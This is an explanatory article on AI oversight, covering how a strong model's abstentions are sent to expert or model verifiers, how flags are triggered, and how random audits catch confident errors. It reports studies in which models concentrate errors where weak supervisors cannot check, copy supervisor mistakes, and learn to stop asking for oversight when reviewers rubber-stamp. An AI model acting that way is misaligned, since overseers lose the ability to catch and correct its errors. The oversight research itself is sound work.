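# Escalating a strong AI model's abstentions to costlier verifiers

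## What it means to escalate a case a model declines to settle

Escalation means sending a case that an AI model declines to settle to a verifier that costs more per case than the model's usual checker. The verifier may be a human expert, a person who checks the case in parts with AI help, a debate between models, or a stronger model that the operators have separate grounds to trust. Escalation is needed because the *strong model*, whose answers or actions are under oversight, is more capable than the *weak supervisor*, the person or smaller model that normally labels or checks its work. Developers train language models largely by having people rate their outputs, and that works only as far as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one.

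### The weak supervisor and the strong model

The standard experiment on this gap comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

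PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would get 0.

On language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The reward modelling result is more worrying because reward modelling is a step in training assistants. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the share recovered on the language tasks to nearly 80%, but no method worked in every setting.

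The problem is still open. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat-preference data and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine AI agents reached 0.97 within five days. But the models under study were very small, with half a billion and four billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

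A model may learn to behave well only where its supervisor can check, because training reinforces the answers that the supervisor approves. Where the supervisor cannot tell right from wrong, a wrong answer that looks right is reinforced just as much as a right one, so training cannot distinguish a model that gives correct answers from one that gives whatever its supervisor would accept. Burns and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their student models often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was correct, so they must have copied some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer, which is encouraging. But the researchers warn that future models will probably have a much better internal picture of human behaviour than their students had of a small model's, which may make it easier to imitate the supervisor.

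Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training a model for human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tried to measure how many of a strong model's errors fall on cases that it knows and its weak supervisor does not. They trained strong models to be harmless on a weak model's labels, then added a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness. They counted a model as "knowing" the answer to a test case if its confidence was above a threshold, 0.75 in their main tests. Their "deception score" is the share of cases turned from right to wrong by the conflict that the strong model knew and the weak one did not. In their illustration, a strong model notices during training that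 its supervisor does not know about amphetamine, and later misbehaves over methamphetamine, a similar drug that the supervisor does not know either. Such errors appeared in almost all the experiments, and the problem grew with the gap in ability between the two models.

This score doesn't justify the word "deception". The experiments created the conflict deliberately, in one condition by directly rewarding harmful predictions, and the score measures where errors occur, not whether the model intended them. A wider gap in ability also means more cases that only the strong model can get right, so the score would rise somewhat even if errors fell at random. Errors in those cases are still a problem for oversight, whether or not they are intended.

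Good behaviour on cases a supervisor can check may not carry over to cases the supervisor can't check, so those need some checking of their own. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested techniques that rely on this carry-over, along with others that use no labels. It made the data less convenient than usual by adding a feature more conspicuous than the truth (such as a remark that some character agrees with one of two solutions), unbalancing the training examples, or mixing in questions with no definite answer. No technique did reliably well on any of these challenges.

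### One case, from question to verdict

Suppose a customer of a software firm asks whether a change to a file-upload program opens a security hole. The strong model's draft answer is that the change is safe. Its weak supervisor, a smaller model, cannot follow the argument about memory handling that supports this answer.

The strong model now *abstains*, meaning that it declines to have its answer accepted without further checking. Abstention usually means refusing to answer, which is how *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it. The survey gives three grounds for refusing: the question has no good answer, the model lacks confidence, or answering would violate human values. In the upload case, the strong model has a complete answer and may be very sure of it, but nobody at the usual level can judge it. The draft answer is sent along with the case.

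Models may not abstain when they should. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent large-scale evaluations in which current models are still poor at abstaining, and notes that fine-tuning can make them worse at it. Those evaluations concern unanswerable questions. Recognising that someone else cannot check an answer is a different judgement, and not obviously an easier one.

When the model abstains, the system marks the case for escalation. A marked case is *flagged*, and all others are *unflagged*. *Escalation* means sending a flagged case to a verifier that costs more per case. Each level of checking is a *tier*. In this example, the weak supervisor is the lowest tier, and a security engineer, who receives the flagged cases, is the *next tier*. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for people and AI agents who work together, includes a version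 of this step. The agent declares an abstention under a category such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and a coordinating program records it and opens an escalation to the appropriate person or group.

The engineer may not get to the case for hours. What happens in the meantime is the *default action*, and there are three possibilities:

- hold: the customer waits for the verdict;
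- refuse: the customer gets no answer;
- let through: the customer gets the unchecked "safe", and the engineer's review becomes an audit after the fact.

The right choice depends on whether a wrong answer would do more harm than a late one. Letting the answer through looks reckless for a security hole, but for a question about printer settings, a hold might do more harm than the occasional mistake. CHAP sets a default for a smaller kind of request, in which an agent halfway through a task asks a person a typed question, such as which of two orders the customer wants to cancel, and proceeds on a preset answer if nobody replies in time.

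The engineer then confirms the draft, corrects it, or finds that she cannot tell either. If she cannot tell, the case can be escalated again, perhaps to a *trusted model*, which is one that its operators have separate grounds to consider honest. The final verdict goes to the customer, and the developer may also use it as a training label. An abstention is therefore not a success in itself. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether a firm can deploy an AI agent, evaluates the human review path as part of the system and selects the oversight policy that meets a reliability target at the lowest expected cost.

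### Too expensive to check, or impossible to check

The supervisor might have failed to settle the upload question because checking the answer would have taken a great deal of work, or because it could not have checked the answer however much work it did. These two problems call for different remedies.

Buck Shlegeris discusses the first reason in his post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). People usually motivate scalable oversight (methods for assessing an AI's actions that keep working when the AI is very capable) with actions too subtle for humans to understand. Shlegeris thinks the more central application is to actions that people could understand if they investigated for long enough, but that are too numerous for anyone to afford investigating them all. Each action has an oversight budget, the amount of human labour someone is willing to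 spend on it, which determines how subtle an action the overseers can resolve. Researchers in this position can still label a few cases themselves, slowly and at high cost. Shlegeris raises the possibility that developers will come to train powerful models on far fewer and far more expensive labels than today, if larger models learn more from each one. He also notes that an affordable check can fall short either because the budget buys too few verdicts or because the verdicts arrive too late.

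The second reason remains however much is spent on review. Bowkis and colleagues describe tasks that lack clear criteria and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Their historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Physicists had the expertise and decades of time to question the idea, but they widely accepted it until experiment and a new theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues add that future AI systems may offer arguments built on concepts that people cannot follow. This is a forecast, and their subject is AI alignment research, where a mistake may do damage before anyone can correct it. But the general point applies wherever reviewers share a blind spot, because even ten reviewers will then agree on the same wrong answer.

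If checking is expensive but possible, the firm can pay for two days of the engineer's time on the cases that deserve it and get a sound verdict. If no person working alone can check a case, the same two days may produce a confident but wrong verdict backed by an expert's authority, which is arguably worse than an open question. The firm then needs a different kind of verifier, a way to break the judgement into parts that a person can check, or a default action that it can accept permanently.

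The boundary between the two kinds of case is not sharp. Shlegeris observes that once checking an action would cost more than an entire AI project can spend, it no longer matters whether the check is possible in principle. The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart, because a reviewer who lacks a concept that an argument depends on may well not notice, and will then mistake a case of the second kind for one of the first.

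Experiments have mostly been limited to the first kind. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes tasks that human specialists can do but unaided people and current general AI systems cannot. The non-specialist acts as the weak supervisor, and the specialist supplies the correct answer. Because a specialist can always check the answer, at a cost, results from these tasks bear on the second kind only by analogy.

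### Where the idea comes from

Machines that decline to answer are much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on automatic character recognition, treated rejection as a third outcome alongside error and correct recognition, and gave each a weight. In his later rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates, an error has a penalty of 1 and declining has a fixed penalty *c*, so with *c* = 0.2 a classifier should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. This fixed penalty doesn't depend on who receives the rejected case. Work on "learning to defer" sends the case to a particular expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier together with a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Amplification and debate,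 both proposed in 2018, address cases that are too hard for the expert as well. Amplification, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes it, builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. Debate has two AI agents argue, in the hope that a judge need only evaluate the one point on which the answer depends.

*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) describes the usual question for language models as when a weak model should pass a case to a stronger one. The receiver is then more capable, more or less by construction. But a strong model that escalates to a person may be sending the case to someone who knows less about it. The next tier costs more per case by definition, but whether it is more often right has to be tested.

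### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a strong model receives 10,000 technical questions a day and would get 500 wrong if it answered them all. It flags 1,000 questions, including 300 that it would have got wrong. The weak supervisor accepts the model's answers to the other 9,000, of which 200 are wrong.

| | Cases per day | Strong model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 |
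| Unflagged | 9,000 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 |

The *escalation rate* is the share of all cases that the model flags, here one in ten. The *escalation budget* is the number of cases, or the money or reviewer time, available for the next tier in a given period. Whether the budget covers 1,000 cases a day is not yet specified in the example, and neither is the next tier's accuracy. The *gain from escalation* is the next tier's accuracy on a set of flagged cases minus the strong model's accuracy on the same cases. It can be negative, because 700 of the flagged answers were already right and a reviewer can mistakenly change them to wrong ones. The 200 errors among the unflagged cases never reach the next tier. A real operator would see only the first column of the table and would have to estimate the second.

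## Deciding which cases to pass up, and finding the ones missed

What escalation can achieve depends on whether the strong model knows the answer to a question and whether its weak supervisor can check that answer.

| | Supervisor can check the answer | Supervisor cannot check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Almost nothing, since the supervisor can accept the answer itself | Confirmation of an answer that is probably right, and a label that the developer can trust |
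| Model does not know the answer | A correct answer in place of one that the supervisor can only reject | The largest gain in accuracy, if the next tier can settle the case |

Yang and colleagues divide cases almost the same way, but their columns depend on whether the weak model itself knows the answer. Being able to check an answer is a broader condition than knowing it, because a supervisor who would never have found a bug may still recognise it when someone points to the line.

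The bottom row of the table holds the cases where the model is unsure of its answer, and the right-hand column holds those the supervisor isn't competent to judge. A system that flagged only doubtful answers would let the confident answer of "safe" in the upload case through unchecked.

The two triggers also send different kinds of cases to the next tier. Cases flagged because the model doubts its answer contain many errors, so a competent reviewer can raise accuracy a good deal. Cases flagged because the supervisor cannot check them may contain few errors, so escalation may not raise accuracy, or may lower it, even though the review was worth having. Operators should therefore record which trigger flagged each case. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a low gain in accuracy means a poor reviewer or a batch of answers that only needed confirming.

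### Measuring the model's doubt

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer. The operator can also ask the model how sure it is, but *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025), a study of factual errors in language models, cites research that found such self-reports often unreliable.

Measuring agreement across samples takes more computation. The operator asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes this *semantic entropy* as a strong signal of fabricated answers. If the model rates the upload change safe in eight of ten samples and unsafe in the other two, the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. Unanimous answers would give 0,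 and an even split would give 0.69. Ten samples require ten generations, but a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations can approximate the result in one pass.

A developer can also train the model to predict whether it knows an answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, do this in four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer each one.
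3. Label the question "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model, with an extra output layer, to predict the label from the question alone.

The output is a probability called P(IK), for "I know". A 14-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 99.6% when asked whether cancer is the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. It gave 13.4% when asked whether "acid snow" is what forms when nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolve in rain.

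Training the predictor requires correct answers, which an operator lacks for cases that nobody at the usual level can check. It must therefore be trained on checkable questions and still work on the others. Lang and colleagues trained it on one set of science questions and tested it on five other datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen known question above a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing scores 50%. On another science set it scored 89%, close to the 92% of a predictor trained on that set. On reading comprehension it scored about 80%. On grade-school mathematics problems it fell to 47.7%, against 69.3% for a predictor trained on them. The researchers conclude that P(IK) generalises across tasks and difficulties, but their mathematics result is no better than chance.

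Training on a weak supervisor's labels can distort confidence too. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They prove that the strong model's calibration error lies within

2√(1 − e^(−d))

of the weak supervisor's, where *d* is the average divergence between the two models' predictions. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has *d* = 0 and inherits the supervisor's calibration error in full. The bound loosens quickly. At *d* = 0.01 it already allows a difference of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2, so it cannot tell an operator how well calibrated a particular student is. The accompanying tests used only GPT-2 and Pythia models, in which the larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. An operator who wants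 to flag on confidence should measure calibration after weak supervision, because a measurement from before it may no longer hold.

### Measuring what the supervisor cannot check

If the weak supervisor is a model, its own confidence can serve as the signal, as in the work of Yang and colleagues. This fails when the supervisor is confidently wrong. An alternative, based on the recipe for P(IK), is to give the supervisor answers whose correctness is known, record whether its verdicts were right, and train a predictor on the results. Lang and colleagues did not test that version, and it would have the same difficulty generalizing to harder questions.

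Distance from cases already reviewed is a cruder signal. A model represents each text as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. If a new case resembles nothing that reviewers have settled before, the supervisor has no track record on anything like it, however confident either model may be. Lang and colleagues use such similarities for another purpose: when the strong model does not know an answer, they adjust the weak label slightly towards the labels of similar questions. Whether the same similarities would make a good trigger for escalation is an open question, because similar texts can still differ in ways that matter. For example, two changes to a file-upload program may look alike although only one of them overruns a buffer.

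### Sending unknown cases down

Lang and colleagues use P(IK) to route training questions, but they send the doubtful ones to the weak supervisor, which is the opposite of escalation. If the strong model's score is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Below that, it trains on the weak supervisor's label, after the adjustment for similar questions. No case goes to a verifier more expensive than the weak supervisor.

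The method outperformed its competitors on all three benchmarks. With GPT-2 supervising the 14-billion-parameter model, it recovered 65% of the performance gap on science questions (against 61% for the best rival), 15% on yes/no reading questions (against 6%) and 35% on commonsense reading (against 31%). With a stronger supervisor, its lead on the yes/no questions shrank to half a percentage point. Also with the stronger supervisor, removing P(IK), so that every question received a weak label, cut the share recovered on commonsense reading from 45% to 21%.

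These results support keeping weak labels away from questions that the strong model can already answer. They provide little evidence about where to send the other questions, because the experiments included no better verifier. GPT-2 was right on only 65% of the science questions, in a balanced yes/no format where guessing gets 50%. Sending a doubtful case down to the supervisor makes sense in the bottom-left cell of the table, where the supervisor can check it and labels are nearly free. In the bottom-right cell, doing so replaces the strong model's guess with the supervisor's. An operator could combine the two policies by trying the supervisor first and escalating only the cases it cannot judge, if there is some way to recognise them.

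Training on the model's own confident answers also reinforces any mistakes among them. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) might not be robust in future models, citing results from Yang and colleagues.

### How readily models escalate

A model that estimates its confidence well must still decide when to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models from four families make that decision. It used records of human decisions: whether guests kept hotel bookings, whether lenders approved loans, whether readers found a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas, served as a side check. The model first made a prediction and then, in a second turn, chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

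Chow's rule gives the correct choice, with the reviewer's time as the penalty for declining. If a review costs *c* and a wrong prediction costs *w*, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*w*. The threshold is 75% if a mistake costs four times as much as a review. Overconfidence lowers the threshold in practice, so a model that overrates its accuracy by 10 points will act whenever its true chance of being right is above 65%.

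To separate the decision to escalate from the model's self-assessment, the researchers included a hint with each case, for example that a simple statistical rule was right for 91% of similar applicants. They varied this percentage to find each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. A model with a higher threshold escalates more.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
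|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means that the line fitted to the model's choices never drops to one half, so the model would mostly escalate even if its predictions were perfect. Neither size nor family predicts the threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 points in one direction, and the two Qwen models by 25 points in the other. All eight models are well behind the current frontier, so the spread matters more than the individual values. An operator who changes only the model might see the escalation rate rise or fall sharply.

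Without the hint, models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models towards the 75% threshold and scored how often each made the right choice.

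| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told that an error costs four times a review | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More thinking before the decision | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling the model the costs had little effect by itself on Qwen, but GPT-5-mini gained 11 points, although the paper's introduction states that this information has no effect by itself. Thinking alone did not help Qwen because it made the model's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. The runs with extended thinking used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

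Fine-tuning had the most striking effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked reasoning that reads the accuracy from the hint, multiplies the error rate by the cost ratio and escalates if the result exceeds 1. The model then chose correctly in almost every test, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training. But the hint had supplied the accuracy, the one number that is hard to know. Without the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%, because the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly on that. At the cost ratio of four, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. A developer can therefore teach a model the decision rule fairly easily, but still needs another way to estimate the accuracy.

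The experiment also defines the correct answer as whatever the human decided, so escalating a case takes time but never produces a wrong verdict. This assumption suits an assistant that predicts its user's preferences, but not a strong model whose reviewer may know less than it does.

### Escalating partway through an answer

In Shaikh's model, the receiver can be wrong. A cheap junior model keeps a running estimate of its chance of finishing with a correct answer, and hands the case to a senior model as soon as it estimates that finishing alone would cost more. The estimate starts at the junior's average success rate. Each token the junior writes supplies a little evidence, such as how evenly its probabilities were spread over the possible next tokens. A formula fitted to past successes and failures converts that evidence into an adjustment, which the junior adds to its estimate on a log-odds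 scale. The conversion has to be learned because an uncertain token is not itself a sign of failure.

Let *B* be the current estimate, *q* the senior's chance of being right, *E* the cost of escalating, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, *k* the cost of each further step and *n* the number of steps left. Escalating costs *E* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and finishing costs *nk* + (1 − *B*)*L*. The junior should therefore escalate when

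*B* < *q* − *E*/*L* + *nk*/*L*

In Shaikh's simulation, which runs for 40 steps with *q* = 0.90, *E* = 0.15, *L* = 1 and *k* = 0.002, the threshold falls from about 0.83 to 0.75. The junior's initial estimate of 0.60 is below the threshold, so this rule escalates most cases before the evidence has come in. A rule that allows for what the next tokens may reveal escalated 40% of cases instead of 68%, and reached 96.0% accuracy instead of 93.4%.

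The term *q* matters most when a strong model escalates to a person. If the reviewer is right on only 60% of escalated cases, the final threshold in this example drops to 0.45, so a model with an estimated 50% chance of being right should keep the case. The reviewer's average accuracy is the wrong value for *q*, because cases that are hard for one tier tend to be hard for the next. Shaikh tried the method on 257 programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter junior model and a 7-billion-parameter senior model from the same family. The senior solved 81% of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the junior failed.

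On those tasks, the running estimate's AUROC for separating eventual successes from failures rose from 0.51 at the start of the answer to 0.76 by the end. Escalating partway through an answer reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than waiting for complete answers and then escalating the least confident. Shaikh's test used one pair of models, one benchmark, one random seed and a fixed threshold in place of the better rule, so it is only a first indication. The saving is also in the junior's computation, which costs far less than a person's time when the next tier is a person.

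### Whether a model has a reason to ask

All of this assumes that the model will escalate when it should, but ordinary training may discourage it from doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

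Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, look for rewards under which asking benefits the agent. At each step, an AI agent chooses to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, while a human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

In the main version, the agent and the human receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and for overseeing. In one experiment, these are 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. In a single step, asking and overseeing together raise the expected reward whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.4%. But if the human always trusts the agent, asking only lowers the reward by 0.1, so the agent learns not to ask. Reviewers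 who approve escalations without checking them may therefore teach a model to stop escalating.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, an agent that gains by switching from asking to playing cannot make the human worse off by doing so. This is true almost by definition when the rewards are identical. When they differ slightly, the paper proves a weaker version that only limits the human's loss, and the limit is loose. If each player's private reward differs from the shared one by up to 0.1 per step, and future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the human may lose up to 40, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

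The test used a 30-billion-parameter language model in scenarios where an assistant uses email, payment services or smart locks. After training, the agent asked the "human" in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The "human" was a second copy of the same model, trained alongside the first, so the result shows that two models can learn to coordinate. The scenarios also specified in advance which states were risky and how much harm an error would do. For cases in the right-hand column of the table, a developer cannot reliably penalize the unsafe action, because no one at the usual level would notice it.

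### Confident errors

The main objection to relying on a model's flags is that the model won't flag an answer that is confident but wrong. Simhi and colleagues looked for such errors in three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then put the same questions in other, harmless prompt settings. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting wrong answers came with high certainty.

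The models apparently had the knowledge. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations to favour correct answers, they removed up to 22% of these errors, but less than 8% of the errors on questions whose answers the models did not know. The first group belongs in the top row of the table even though the answers are wrong, so a perfect P(IK) predictor would mark those cases as known and leave them unflagged.

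Combining several confidence measures may not help much. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports errors of this type in which two measures both indicated certainty: the answer's probability was high and its semantic entropy was low. Even at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, a substantial share of the errors fell on the confident side, and many correct answers had low certainty. Raising the threshold would catch some more errors but would also flag many correct answers. The share of errors made with high confidence may be quite different in a current frontier model, but there is no reason to assume it is zero.

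In Shaikh's simulation, when 30% of the junior's failures carried the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. An operator watching only the number of escalations would see a lighter workload and might take it for an improvement.

### Auditing unflagged cases at random

To address the objection, the operator can review a random sample of unflagged cases, regardless of what the model or any other signal indicates about them. Confident errors will appear in the sample about as often as they occur among all unflagged cases.

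Suppose reviewers audit 300 unflagged cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among unflagged cases is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

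| Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Audited cases needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the running example, 200 of the 9,000 unflagged answers are wrong, a rate of 2.2%. A sample of 300 would contain about seven errors on average, and only about one such sample in a thousand would contain none. The audit would almost certainly find some errors, but it would give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Seven errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from 0.9% to 4.8%, or between about 85 and 430 wrong answers a day.

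An audit of 300 cases a day would take nearly a third as much reviewing as the 1,000 escalations. The operator can instead spread the 300 cases over a week, as long as neither the model nor the mix of questions changes much during that time. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 cases will probably never appear in an audit of this size. If a single such mistake would be a disaster, the operator needs protection that does not depend on sampling.

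The auditor must also be able to recognise the errors. The weak supervisor has already accepted all 9,000 answers, so if asked again it would mostly repeat its own mistakes. The sample has to go to the next tier or another verifier, such as a second model. If that auditor catches only half the errors, 300 clean verdicts support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate, not 1%. The audit could also miss errors if the strong model can tell which cases will be audited, so the model should have no way to tell.

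An operator might sample some cases more heavily than others, auditing one in ten of those that resemble nothing reviewed before and one in a hundred of the rest. This finds more errors for the same money if the model errs more often on unfamiliar cases. Every case still needs some chance of selection, and the operator needs to record that chance.

### Why flagged cases alone mislead

In the running example, the model is right on 70% of flagged cases and 95% of all cases, so an operator who reviews only flagged cases can underestimate its accuracy. The operator can also overestimate it by dividing the 300 errors found in review by all 10,000 cases, which gives an error rate of 3% when the true rate is 5%.

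Trends in accuracy on flagged cases can also mislead. Suppose the model gets better at flagging, so that its 1,000 flagged cases now include 400 of the 500 errors, up from 300. Its accuracy on flagged cases drops from 70% to 60%, but the number of errors that reach customers unreviewed falls from 200 to 100. A manager who saw figures only for flagged cases would conclude that the model had become worse.

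The random audit corrects the estimate. Reviewers judge every flagged case, so each of those verdicts counts once. They judge 300 of the 9,000 unflagged cases, so each of those verdicts counts 30 times. With 300 errors among the flagged cases and seven in the audit, the estimated total is 300 + 7 × 30 = 510 errors in 10,000 cases, or 5.1%. The uncertainty comes entirely from the audit, and the range is about 3.8% to 7.3%. If the operator samples some groups more heavily than others, each verdict counts as one divided by its case's chance of selection.

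Retraining on flagged cases alone raises the same problem and makes it harder to notice. The strong model's answer is wrong in 30% of the cases reviewers see, so a P(IK) predictor trained on their verdicts would greatly overestimate the error rate on ordinary questions. Confident errors are never flagged, so the training set has no examples that could correct the model's misplaced confidence. If the developer fills the gap by treating unflagged answers as correct, as Lang and colleagues do above their threshold, the 200 wrong answers are labeled correct in the training data, which would tend to make the next model even more confident in them.

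Adding the audited cases, with the same weights, restores the proportions of the original 10,000 and supplies examples of confident errors. Unlike a collection of flagged cases, the audited sample can also be used as a calibration set for choosing a threshold. But training on only seven errors, each with a weight of 30, would let a few odd cases dominate what the model learns about its own mistakes. A developer would do better to wait for a month of audits, which would contain about 200 errors.

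## Expert reviewers and stronger trusted models as the next tier

The flagged cases and the audit sample both need a judge, usually a human expert or another AI model. An operator who uses an expert mostly has to decide how to run the review, but one who uses a model first needs a reason to believe its verdicts.

### What the expert receives

In the upload example, the security engineer could receive only the customer's question and the code, or she could also receive the strong model's answer of "safe", with or without its argument about memory handling. The argument saves her time by directing her to particular lines. But it also draws her attention away from the others, where any flaw the model overlooked probably is.

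A compromise is to show the reviewer the evidence but not the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared kinds of AI help for people checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs. Reviewers relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

Showing reviewers two candidate answers instead of one doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw the model's top two answers to 122 low-confidence questions, the kind an operator would probably flag. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and participants still adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time.

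### Seeing the model's answer first

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when reviewers know the model's answer before they start checking. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know much about.

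For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (in fact, 75% of the time), and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list from GPT-4 of points to research.

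Participants were right on 74% of questions without the list and 73% with it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without review would have scored 75%, so escalating to these reviewers slightly reduced accuracy.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they did research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although the increases were smaller. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The effect also appeared among later recruits, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

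These results don't establish that seeing the answer first made anyone less accurate. Ten other people did the research without any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that seeing the model's answer moves reviewers' accuracy closer to the model's, which helps weak reviewers and holds back strong ones. If so, hiding the answer matters most for strong reviewers, the ones an operator would most want to hire. However, the conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), cautions that the bias may not carry over to settings where checking is easier, for example because the judges are experts.

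Earlier experiments had looked more encouraging. In Anthropic's 2022 work on scalable oversight, people who could talk to a language model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, accuracy was highest when participants did not consult the model. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. This strategy raises average accuracy, but reviewers often don't know the answer in flagged cases, so they would end up accepting whatever the model wrote.

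An independent verdict is useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's. Suppose the model is right on 75% of two-choice questions, a reviewer who has not seen its answers is right on 73%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 61.5% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. The operator can accept those answers and spend more on the remaining 38.5%, where the two are about equally likely to be right. In practice, the model and the reviewer share some errors, so the true figure would be lower than 89%. A reviewer who has already read the model's answer will agree with it more often, and her agreement will be weaker evidence that it is right.

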